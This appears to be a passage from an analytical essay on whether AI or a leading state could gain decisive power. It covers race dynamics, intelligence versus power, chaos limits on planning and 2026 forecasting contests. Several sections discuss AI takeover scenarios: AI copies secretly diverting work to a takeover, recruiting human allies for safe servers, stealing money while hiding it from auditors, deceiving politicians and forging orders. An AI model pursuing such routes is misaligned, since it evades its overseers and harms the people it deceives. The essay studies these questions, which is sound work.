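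A rival government may also be too slow to stop a leader by force. If it needs three months to detect a project, debate the evidence and authorise an attack, a leader working at 10 times normal speed makes 2.5 years of ordinary progress in that time. The rival would therefore have to act before AI takes over the research, when the evidence of danger is weakest and an attack is hardest to justify.

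The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weaker than the name suggests. A country with secure nuclear forces can wait and retaliate after an attack, but sabotage of an AI project has to happen before the rival's project succeeds, so both sides have reason to strike early. A state whose data centre is bombed might respond with force, and it might have nuclear weapons. Repeated minor sabotage could also lead developers to hide their projects, making them harder for rivals to monitor.

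The threat is most credible against a large, visible project that depends on a few sites. It probably offers little protection against a secret project, and it does not deter an AI that is acting for itself and does not care what happens to its makers' country. The theory is therefore a good reason to doubt that a leader could openly spend several years building a decisive advantage, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could build one secretly in a few months.

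### How belief in a decisive prize changes rivals' behaviour

The belief that the winner will take everything can change a race even if it is false. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer safety precautions. In the model, the danger rises with the number of teams and with how much each would hate to see another win. It also rises when the teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to take fewer precautions. Publishing measures such as pretraining loss could therefore increase the danger, although rivals could hardly verify an agreement to slow down without some shared measure.

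A small example shows how the size of the prize matters. Suppose two equally capable states each choose whether to be careful or to rush. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, while a state that rushes alone has a 70 percent chance. The risk of a disaster in which each state loses 100 points is 5 percent if both are careful, 15 percent if one rushes and 25 percent if both do.

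If winning is worth 10 points, each state does better by being careful, whatever the other does. Rushing alone adds 2 points of expected prize but 10 points of expected loss. If both states believe that winning is worth 100 points, rushing alone adds 20 points of expected prize and the same 10 points of expected loss, so both rush. Each then expects 25 points, but would have expected 45 if both had been careful. The technology and its dangers are the same in both cases, which differ only in how much the states believe winning is worth.

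Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a more hopeful conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). A state that expects superintelligence to be decisive should also expect its rivals to see the danger and perhaps go to war to prevent it. Suppose the risk of war lowers both states' payoffs by another 15 points as soon as either rushes. A state that rushes alone then expects 40 points, less than the 45 it gets if both are careful. But if the other state is rushing, it expects 10 points if it rushes too and none if it stays careful. Each state should therefore be careful if it trusts the other to be careful, and rush if it does not.

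## Separating skill at hard tasks from the power to reach goals

A country or company that got years ahead in AI research would still have to turn its AI's skill into control over people who did not want to obey. Many writers overlook this step because a common definition of intelligence already includes success at reaching goals.

### A definition that contains its conclusion

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common. They concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

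On this definition, a superintelligent AI is better than anyone else at achieving goals, so it must be powerful. That conclusion follows from the definition alone, without any evidence about armies, laws or factories. But a system that proves theorems and writes software better than any human might still not be intelligent in this sense, so somebody would have to show that it was.

The mathematical version of the definition is more careful. An agent π (a person, animal or machine) acts in an environment μ and receives rewards. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, which is never more than 1. The agent's intelligence is then

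Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, and *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 13 bits to describe counts an eighth as much as one that takes 10. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it does very well in one fairly complicated environment and badly in almost all the others.

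This formula separates the agent from its circumstances. An army or a bank account counts as part of the environment, so a prisoner and a president with identical minds get the same score. The score is also an average, so an agent with a high score can still fail in a particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes, asks "Yes or No?" about each, and hands over the note if the player says yes. A sensible player soon says yes every time and is shot on the thirteenth yes, while a less intelligent player who missed the pattern might survive.

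Some environments also limit what any agent can achieve. In another of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two fair coins are tossed. The best strategy is to guess one every time, which wins half the rounds on average, however intelligent the player is.

An average needs weights, and people disagree about those as well. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this reason for the weighting. The choice of weights can decide which system counts as more intelligent. Suppose one system scores 0.9 at proving theorems and 0.2 at building political coalitions, while another scores 0.4 and 0.8. The first system wins by 0.725 to 0.5 if theorems count for three-quarters of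 the total, but the second wins by 0.7 to 0.375 if coalitions do.

An AI could perform well on average across all possible environments and still have little power in the actual world. Success in the actual world does imply power, but nobody can infer that success from a mathematics exam. It is therefore clearer to define superintelligence by the cognitive work it can do and to treat its power as a separate claim.

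### Power that comes from other people

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once defined intelligence in a conversation much as Legg and Hutter do. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel (2026) writes in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that the same reasoning would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

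Legg and Hutter can answer the Stalin example by pointing out that he succeeded in one environment, whereas their measure of intelligence depends on how the same mind would have done in thousands of others. But the example does count against assuming that a very intelligent agent will end up in charge.

Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives its president much authority. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people because their designers removed everything except strategic reasoning.

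Companies currently make their AI systems smarter by training them on particular valuable tasks, such as coding, and Patel thinks skill at those tasks is not strongly correlated with power. Patel accepts that an AI could seek power and that a digital mind could have whatever skills Trump has, but argues that training an AI to code may not produce those skills.

Skill at hard tasks probably doesn't lead to legitimate authority, since nobody becomes a head of government by writing good software. But it may lead to access. Computers control bank accounts, power stations and factories, and a system that is very good at coding may also be very good at breaking into those computers, which wouldn't require anyone to trust it. How much power this could give the system depends on what software controls and how well its defenders protect it.

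### Swedish test scores

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman compare the average intelligence scores of Swedish men in several occupations. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and members of parliament about 0.7. On a bell curve, a man at the doctors' average outscores about 88 percent of men, and one at the parliamentarians' average about 76 percent. Yet the chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman conclude that the intelligence these tests measure matters less in jobs that involve decisions over longer periods or about more people, and they use this to support their wider argument about the limits of long-range planning.

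The figures come from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), which links politicians' records to tests that the Swedish military gave to about 90 percent of men born between 1951 and 1980, most of them at age 18. The tests covered problem solving and numerical, verbal, spatial and technical ability, and the military converted the results to a scale from 1 to 9.

Barak and Edelman copied the scores correctly, but those scores cover only 2011. Across six elections between 1991 and 2010, members of parliament averaged 6.7, compared with 6.4 in the 2011 figures. A score of 6.7 is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, level with the large companies' chief executives in 2011 but still below the doctors, who scored 7.4.

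In the original study, Dal Bó and colleagues also reached a much more favourable conclusion about intelligence. They asked whether a democracy can choose able leaders, and found that Sweden does. The average score was 5.1 in the population, 5.6 among people who stood for a local council and lost, 6.0 among councillors, 6.4 among mayors and 6.7 in parliament. Elected politicians' lead over their own siblings was 70 percent as large as their lead over the public, so family background explains only a small part of the difference.

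Parliamentarians' average score, 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, can reflect quite strong selection. If their scores are spread as widely as everyone else's, a man two standard deviations above the mean is about five times as likely to sit in parliament as a man of average intelligence. The same calculation for medicine gives a ratio of about 11. These ratios don't measure how much a higher score would help a particular candidate, since many clever men may simply prefer medicine to politics.

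The military also rated each man's potential as a leader. In 2011, university economists scored higher than members of parliament on the intelligence test (7.0 to 6.4) but lower on leadership (5.9 to 6.6). This supports Patel's view that power depends heavily on other traits. But the leadership score partly depends on the intelligence score. Only men who scored at least 5 on the intelligence test were interviewed for leadership, and the psychologist who interviewed them had already seen their results.

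Another study of Swedish chief executives also found mixed results. One of its researchers told Science Norway that chief executives do not belong to any "cognitive elite". However, top executives were in the highest 5 percent of the population on a combination of the traits the study measured.

### Minds outside the human range

None of these data describe a mind much more capable than a human one. The Swedish test gives the same top score to the highest 4 percent of men, so it cannot distinguish a very clever man from a genius. The calculation above is worthless for a mind ten standard deviations above the mean. It would make that mind about 4,400 times as likely as an average man to be in parliament, but nobody like that has ever stood for election, and an AI cannot stand. An AI would also differ from the men in the data in other ways, since they all had a body, a nationality and a vote,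 and could not copy themselves.

The data can therefore refute the idea that the cleverest person in a group automatically ends up in charge, but they can't show what would happen if the difference in intelligence were far larger, or if the cleverer party started without rights or property.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) argues that human ability varies a great deal in at least some fields, in reply to some people's view that humans are too similar in ability for comparisons between them to be useful. In chess, the best and worst human players are about 2,000 rating points apart, and the gap between random moves and amateur play may be no larger. AI took about four decades to get from amateur to world-champion level. This is good evidence about chess, but chess has fixed rules and an agreed winner, and nobody has a comparable scale for measuring the ability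 to gain power.

Comparisons between species have a different problem. Grace points out that elephants have not defeated gnats and do not rule them, despite being much more intelligent. But elephants have nothing to gain from ruling gnats, so the example does not show what happens when the more intelligent side wants something the other side is defending. Legg and Hutter joke that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

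### Groups, copies and social skill

Sceptics and believers agree that intelligence does far more for groups than for individuals. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well it does. Part of the national correlation probably exists because rich countries have better schools and healthier children, which raise IQ scores. Patel also gives a historical example that doesn't depend on test scores. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

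Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from what millions of other people discovered and from the systems that let them work together. So we should not expect a single AI slightly smarter than the best human to produce slightly better technology than humanity does. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

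This is a good objection to the picture of one brilliant machine outwitting the world, but it is much weaker against AI in general, because a company can run many copies of the same system. One reply to Patel on the EA Forum imagines thousands of nearly identical copies, each combining a great physicist's understanding of nature with a successful politician's understanding of people. Human groups have to find different people with those abilities and persuade them to cooperate. Grace also expects AI systems to be better than humans at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. However, copies of one model may share mistakes, and they may lack knowledge that people pick up only by working in a particular factory or government office.

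The EA Forum reply also treats understanding people as something an AI could learn. Training could improve an AI's skill at persuading people, reading their motives and building alliances, as it has improved coding. Barak and Edelman doubt that AI will become extraordinarily good at manipulation. They argue that even a large advantage in intelligence helps little when you try to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. The analogy is weak. Dogs do not understand arguments, whereas adults can respond to arguments, bribes and threats, and people do control dogs very well by controlling their food. Their essay uses GPT-3 and DALL-E as its examples of successful AI, so newer measurements of persuasion are better evidence than the comparison with dogs.

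Even so, social skill is useful only to someone with the social position to use it. A gifted negotiator cannot negotiate if nobody will meet with them. If people know that a speaker is an AI with its own aims, they may distrust it more as it becomes more persuasive.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could overpower humanity without being smarter than people. The post assumes for the sake of argument that AIs are about as capable as humans working remotely and that they coordinate against humanity. Whether they would want to do so is a separate question.

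Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Once a company has trained its first human-level system, it can use the same computers to run copies. Karnofsky assumes that such a system arrives around 2036 and uses a forecasting model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate the costs. He estimates that the company could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and do research that lets each computer run more copies.

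The conclusion depends on the ratio between the computing power needed to train a system and the computing power needed to run it, which could be very different from the ratio Karnofsky used. Suppose a system trained with 10^26 operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took, were as capable as a human worker, and each copy needed 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run about 32,000 copies for a year. To run 300 million copies, each needing the same computing power, the training run would have to be nearly 10,000 times as large. A workforce of 32,000 is the size of a large company, and no company that size has threatened to overpower the world.

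This lower figure is not a firm limit either. A large AI company owns more chips than one training run needs, better algorithms reduce the computing needed to run each copy, and a copy may work faster than a person. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected the computers used for training in about 2027 to be able to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. One million copies at 10 times human speed would do as much thinking as 10 million people.

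The number of copies also matters less if most of them are busy with other work. Grace argues that the important quantities are the total cognitive labour done by AI and how much of it goes towards the AIs' own goals. If each of 32,000 copies can secretly spend 1 percent of its time on a takeover, the plot has the equivalent of 320 full-time workers. With 300 million copies, it has the equivalent of 3 million.

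The most obvious objection is that people could switch the computers off. Karnofsky admits that this would make things harder for the AIs but expects a large population of them to find safe servers somewhere, for instance by recruiting human allies who rent property for them. This reply depends on more than the number of AIs, because they would first have to get safe property and loyal allies. Karnofsky's reasoning makes it plausible that AI could match humanity in the amount of skilled thinking, but whether this would be enough depends on what else a takeover requires.

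### What reaching a goal requires besides intelligence

An air force needs both planes and pilots. If it has 100 planes and 80 pilots, hiring 20 more pilots puts 20 more planes in the air, but hiring another 200 after that puts up no more. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei uses the example of planes and pilots to introduce what he calls the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a particular task and how soon.

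Amodei names five things that limit the returns to intelligence. The outside world limits how fast work can go. Cells, for example, take days to grow however clever the biologist is. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have too few accelerator results to choose between their ideas. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. People impose constraints through laws, habits and institutions. Finally, nobody can break the laws of physics.

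Chaos and physical law are limits on everyone. The other three point to inputs that one actor may have and another may lack:

- information that nobody can work out by thinking, such as a rival's secret plans or the result of an experiment
- access to whatever has to change, such as a laboratory, a computer network or a minister's office
- materials, including machines, energy, chips and the money to buy them
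- time for physical processes to finish and for people to respond
- authority, meaning a right to decide that other people recognise
- the cooperation of those who must do the work, or at least refrain from stopping it

Amodei was writing about projects such as curing diseases, which nearly everyone wants to succeed. Someone trying to dominate the world would face the same limits, and also opponents who deliberately withhold these inputs. But Amodei counts the law as a constraint partly because a well-behaved AI would not want to break it. An AI or a government that didn't care about the law wouldn't be constrained by it until someone enforced it.

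The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a simpler distinction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay that compares AI to electricity and the internet. They separate intelligence into capability (what a system can do) and power (its ability to change the world around it). Capability can grow without power growing as much if people restrict what systems may control. This distinction is close to the one between skill at tasks and success at reaching goals, and it has the advantage of treating the step from one to the other as partly a human choice.

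However, people may choose badly. Karnofsky expects companies and governments to give AI a large role in the economy, and perhaps in weapons, because it is useful. A company that keeps a human in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Separating capability from power helps identify where people could stop a dangerous system, but it doesn't show that they would.

### A proved theorem and a changed policy

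Proving a difficult theorem and getting a government to end its limits on AI chip exports would both take an AI a great deal of thinking. Comparing these goals shows how much inputs other than thinking matter.

| Input | Proving the theorem | Ending the export limits |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The problem and the published mathematics, which anyone can read | Who really decides, what they want and what opponents are offering them, much of it private |
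| Access | A computer | Meetings with ministers and legislators, who choose whom they see |
| Materials | Computing power | Money for a campaign, and people or organisations to spend it |
| Time | However long the search for a proof takes | Consultations, the legislature's calendar and perhaps the next election |
| Authority | None, because a correct proof is correct whoever wrote it | A majority of votes and a minister's signature |
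| Cooperation | Somebody to run a program that checks the proof | Officials who apply the new rule, and opponents who fail to block it |

Proving the theorem takes little besides intelligence and computing power. If human mathematicians would need 15 months, an AI that thinks 90 times as fast would finish in about five days. Suppose the change of policy would also take 15 months, with three for research and drafting and 12 for consultation, bargaining and a vote. If the AI does the research and drafting 90 times as fast, the whole process still takes just over 12 months.

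Besides saving time, the AI could make a lobbyist more persuasive. Suppose five people must all agree to the change, and a human lobbyist has an independent 50 percent chance of persuading each of them. The lobbyist then has about a 3 percent chance of persuading all five. If an AI adviser raises each chance to 80 percent, the overall chance rises to about 33 percent, more than ten times as high. Better persuasion can therefore be extremely valuable in politics, even though it doesn't guarantee success. But if one of the five will never agree, the overall chance is zero until somebody replaces or bypasses that person.

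How hard it is to change the policy also depends on who is trying. A trade minister who asks for the AI's help already has the access and much of the authority. An AI acting for itself would have to find a politician to act for it or deceive several of them, and it would have to hide its role if they would refuse a request from an AI.

### Reading power off test scores

An AI that passes a very hard test can't necessarily do everything of similar difficulty in the world. The test's designer has to provide nearly everything the system needs besides skill. The system gets a clear question, the relevant material and permission to answer, and nobody tries to stop it. The score measures what the system can do when it doesn't have to secure these conditions itself.

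Narayanan makes a milder version of this point in slides about *AI as Normal Technology*, where he warns that evaluating a model does not show whether products built on it are useful. He separates inventing a method from building products that use it, and both from the later stages in which people adopt those products and adapt to them. A language model is an invention, a code editor with a language model inside it is a product, and people who use the editor to make simple apps are early adopters. If the gap between a model and a useful product is large, the gap between a model and control of a country should be larger, since many people would be trying to make the model fail.

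The difference between skill at hard tasks and the power to reach goals is easiest to see in people. Grace remarks that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Passing a hard test didn't give its members soldiers, votes or factories.

### Assuming that missing inputs stay missing

Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they treat the matter as settled because an AI lacks something, such as a body or legal authority. An AI might make up for what it lacks in the ways people do, by paying others to do physical work, advising a minister who follows the advice, or stealing access.

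Amodei's essay is often useful to sceptics because it lists limits on what intelligence can achieve, but he also argues that intelligence increasingly finds ways round them. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. The delay suggests that they lacked an idea rather than faster experiments. Amodei thinks that with many more talented researchers, such major discoveries could come at least ten times as fast, partly because many of them don't depend on one another. If 100 experiments take a month each, a single laboratory needs more than eight years to do them one after another, while 100 laboratories can do them in a month. The extra laboratories don't help if each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

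Some readers think Amodei is still too cautious. In the LessWrong discussion of his essay, one commenter asks how anybody could be sure the bottlenecks can't be avoided, when AI might put more thought into them than civilisation has so far put into any topic. Another suggests that human-like robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold. These are reasonable grounds for doubting that any particular obstacle is permanent, but they don't show that AI would overcome every obstacle, or do so before rivals reacted.

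An AI that lacks an input needs other inputs to get it. To buy a factory, for example, it needs money and a seller. Grace points out that payment for an AI's work will normally go to its owners, so an AI that has earned a billion dollars for a company may be unable to buy a single chip for itself. It could steal the money, but it would have to hide the theft from auditors who may also be using AI. Authority is harder to take than money, because a forged order works only until somebody checks it, and soldiers who learn that it came from a machine may stop obeying.

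A government can skip most of this sequence because it already has these inputs, so better advice can take effect the same day. At the same level of skill, AI should therefore increase a strong state's power sooner than a company's, and much sooner than that of an AI that starts with only the access its owners have allowed it.

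## Finding where prediction and planning run out

Even an actor with money, access and authority has to choose a plan, and its success depends partly on events that nobody can foresee. A cleverer planner could do far better than people do now in some kinds of work, but there is almost no room to improve in others.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) calls the difference between human ability and the best possible ability "headroom", and compares it in three games. Almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so a superintelligence could do no better. Chess has a lot of headroom, and computers have beaten the best human players since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan a shot beyond the first few bounces, because tiny differences in how the ball starts soon become large differences in where it goes.

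An AI gains little over people at tasks that are very easy or nearly impossible, because people already perform close to the limit of what can be done. It can gain more at tasks between these extremes. A bid for world domination would probably involve all three kinds. Counting the votes in a committee is easy, and designing a better drone probably leaves a lot of room to improve on human work. Working out whether a bank failure this spring will bring down a particular government in two years may be beyond anyone.

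### Why better measurement adds so little time

A system is chaotic if small errors in what you know about it grow exponentially. If the error at the start is *E*, then after time *t* it is *E* × e^(λ*t*), where λ is the rate of growth. A forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest size you can tolerate, so the usable horizon is

*T* = ln(tolerance / initial error) / λ

Suppose errors double every day (λ is about 0.69 per day) and you can tolerate an error 1,000 times as large as the one you start with. Your forecast is then good for about ten days. Measuring 1,000 times more accurately extends it to about 20 days, and a 30-day forecast requires measuring a million times more accurately than at first. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes this as a logarithmic return on reducing the initial error.

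Intelligence can help a forecaster measure better or find a question that tolerates larger errors, but it can't change the rate at which errors grow (λ) unless the forecaster also acts on the system. Heninger and Johnson put the limit for weather forecasts at about ten days, after which simulations do worse than historical averages, while others put it at about two weeks. Pinball is harder to predict because the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom would grow to more than two centimetres, nearly the width of the ball.

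Averages usually stay predictable in a chaotic system. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next June, but June will almost certainly be warmer than January. In some systems the averages also shift unpredictably, though Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find patterns there that people have missed.

Human brains may be partly chaotic too. AI Impacts reports that when networks of neurons behave chaotically, errors typically multiply in less than a second. If this chaos affects people's decisions, an AI could not rehearse a conversation on a simulated minister to find the words that would work, because the simulation would soon diverge from the real person. But most manipulation doesn't need such precision. A fraudster who sends a million messages only needs to know roughly how many people will reply.

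It is much less clear that politics and economies behave like weather. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues compared ordinary forecasters with superforecasters, who had the best records in forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as the others did 60 days ahead. If errors about politics doubled daily, those 240 extra days would have required information 2^240 times as accurate, which is absurd. So the kind of chaos in the example above can't be what limits political forecasts, and skill evidently lets people forecast much further ahead.

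### The case that long-term planning favours nobody

The best-known argument from unpredictability to safety comes from Barak and Edelman. They distinguish short-term work, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, which people can judge on its own merits, from long-term strategy, which nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. They argue that uncertainty grows the further ahead a strategist looks, until the most sophisticated forecast is no better than a rule of thumb. Extra information processing therefore helps a lot with engineering and much less with running a country for a decade. Part of their evidence is the Swedish test scores.

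Barak and Edelman also argue that a malicious AI with long-term plans would face people who had their own AI systems for writing code, finding security flaws and analysing data. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other with AI in every job. They expect the second firm to have little or no advantage. They say AI could take over only if systems with long-term goals were far more useful than systems without such goals, and they see little reason to expect this.

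This argument improves on those that compare a future AI with present-day humans. However, AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that people with narrow AI tools could hold their own against a superintelligence. Barak and Edelman show at most that the advantage shrinks as the horizon lengthens, and a small advantage can still be enough to win. Suppose one planner makes the right call 55 percent of the time and its rival 50 percent. After 100 decisions of equal importance, the better planner has about a 74 percent chance of being ahead, and after 1,000 decisions about 99 percent. An AI that could break a ten-year strategy into thousands of quick decisions would benefit from this far more than one that had to rely on a few large ones.

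Their division of jobs is also too neat. A reader of their essay objected that Richard Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture was a long-term plan whose value was far from obvious until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. The reader added that many chief executives think mainly about the next quarter.

### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

Barak and Edelman also expected training to favour short-term systems. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and developers reward it if it succeeds. If the reward comes only at the end, and every step carries some risk of a fatal mistake, the chance of reaching the reward falls exponentially with the length of the task. With a 1 percent risk per step, a system gets through 100 steps about 37 percent of the time, but through 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts, which leaves it almost no successes to learn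 from.

The claim that reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings was fair in 2022 but is no longer true. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, and AI systems have since solved important open problems in mathematics, which can require very long chains of reasoning.

The exponential problem turned out to be manageable partly because these systems don't start from nothing. Pretraining already makes fatal mistakes rarer, and reducing the risk per step from 1 percent to 0.1 percent makes 1,000 steps about as easy as 100 were before. The feasible length of a task is thus inversely proportional to this risk, whereas the prediction horizon in a chaotic system grows only with the logarithm of accuracy. Hilton and colleagues (2023), whom a commenter quotes under *You can’t predict a game of pinball*, also found slower than exponential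 growth. The number of attempts a system needed was a fixed amount for the task plus an amount proportional to the task's horizon.

Many mistakes are also reversible. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished the video game *Pokémon Red* in May 2026, in about 112,000 steps. If every mistake had been fatal, it would have needed to make fewer than one mistake per 160,000 steps to have an even chance of finishing. But the game lets a player try again after losing a battle, whereas a failed coup can't be retried.

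The claim about training has held up poorly, but the claim about strategy is still largely untested. A proof is short-term work in Barak and Edelman's sense, however long it takes, because a mathematician can check it without waiting to see what happens. Nobody can train an AI on thousands of ten-year attempts to dominate a real country, or reset the country after each failure. Developers could use simulations instead, but how much those helped would depend on whether the simulated opponents behaved like real ones.

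### What randomising opponents can guarantee

Opponents can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose. The political scientist Alex Weisiger points out in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that adversaries in war learn to vary their choices at random, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. As a result, he writes, even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant part of the time.

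A small game shows why. An attacker can strike in the north or the south, and the defender can guard only one. The table gives the attacker's chance of success.

| | Defender guards the north | Defender guards the south |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker strikes north | 20% | 80% |
| Attacker strikes south | 60% | 0% |

Suppose the defender rolls a die in secret and guards the north on a roll of one to four and the south on a five or six. A strike in either place then succeeds 40 percent of the time, even if the attacker is a genius who has read everything the defender ever wrote.

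Weisiger gives the German conquest of France in 1940 as a real example. The plan depended on deceiving the French and British about where the main attack would come. If their generals had recognized the deception sooner, they could have encircled the attacking army. A superintelligent adviser might have found the best available plan, but that plan would still have been a gamble.

The cap holds only while the defender's choice is random and stays secret. A general who always guards the north raises the attacker's chance to 60 percent. If the attacker can read the defender's orders before striking, the chance rises to about 67 percent, even though the die is fair. Speed can have the same effect. Researchers at the Ishikawa laboratory built a robot that wins at rock-paper-scissors by watching the human hand with a high-speed camera rather than guessing the person's move.

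An AI can also change the numbers in the table by designing better weapons. Suppose its weapons succeed in the north 70 percent of the time against a guarded position and 90 percent against an unguarded one, and in the south 60 and 80 percent. The defender's best mixture now leaves the attacker a 75 percent chance. Randomising therefore limits what an AI can gain from outguessing its opponents, but not what it can gain from better technology.

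An attacker's chance of success also depends on how many times it can try. With a 40 percent chance on each attempt, it has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. This helps a state that can absorb four defeats, but not an AI whose makers would shut it down after the first.

### The forecasting contests of 2026

Contests between people and AI systems offer some evidence about how much room there is to improve at predicting public events. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a seasonal cup that anyone can enter. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions covered about four months, and their topics included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or a European Union country would restrict the building of data centres. Entrants scored more points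 the closer they were to the right answer and the longer they stayed close. Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

The scoring rewards persistence as well as insight, which suits a system that can follow the news on every question all day. The human entrants were also not necessarily the world's best forecasters. In the spring cup, one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 33rd in a field of 1,130 people, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. All 32 entrants who beat it were among the 54 who took part most fully.

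Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between bots and ten professional forecasters whom it chooses for their track records. In the early 2026 comparison, described in *FutureEval Spring Results*, both sides answered the same 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves, while the bots had the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on other questions and combined each team's forecasts into one. When an event happens, the bots' score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability), so the bots lose about 15 points if they said 60 percent and the professionals said 70 percent.

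The bots' average scores show how fast the gap closed.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means roughly that when the professionals gave 50 percent to what happened, the bots gave 41 percent. At the summer score of −0.26, the bots gave 49.9 percent. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calculates that two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94 percent of the time by chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so including more bots did not improve the forecasts.

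A separate test, ForecastBench, gave a similar result. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasting, but its objection is fair and makes Metaculus's live comparison the better evidence.

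### Why a tie does not reveal a ceiling

Even if AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters, the scores can't show that both have reached the limit of what anyone can know. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, forecasting has no absolute scale, so a contest only ranks the entrants against one another.

A tie between the professionals and the bots doesn't show how much better a forecaster could do. Suppose both give an event a 70 percent chance. If the best possible forecast from the available evidence was 72 percent, a perfect forecaster would have beaten both by about 0.1 points on average. If it was 90 percent, the margin would have been almost 12 points. Chess computers were also once level with the world champion, and then went far beyond human ability.

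Comparisons with market prices hint that forecasting may be near its ceiling. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 entries on ForecastBench did worse than the market price the test had shown them, and that none demonstrably beat it. However, Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch made 6 percent on a $100,000 portfolio, starting in June, by betting where its AI disagreed with the market. A developer at another company turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but with many people gambling, one such win could easily be luck.

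Two close seasons between the bots and the professionals are too few to show that prediction is reaching a limit. The evidence would be stronger if the bots stayed level with the professionals for several years while AI kept improving at everything else. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) predicts that the bots will keep improving, partly because some of their faults are basic, such as being unable to read certain web pages.

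The contests also leave out much of what a planner needs to know, including what will happen if it takes one action instead of another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now using a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. Nobody has a comparable test for forecasts that run over many years.

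AI is one of the subjects that forecasters predict worst. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems (seven famous problems in mathematics) that year, and it did. An actor that has to judge how long its lead will last must make the same kind of forecast.

### Steering instead of predicting

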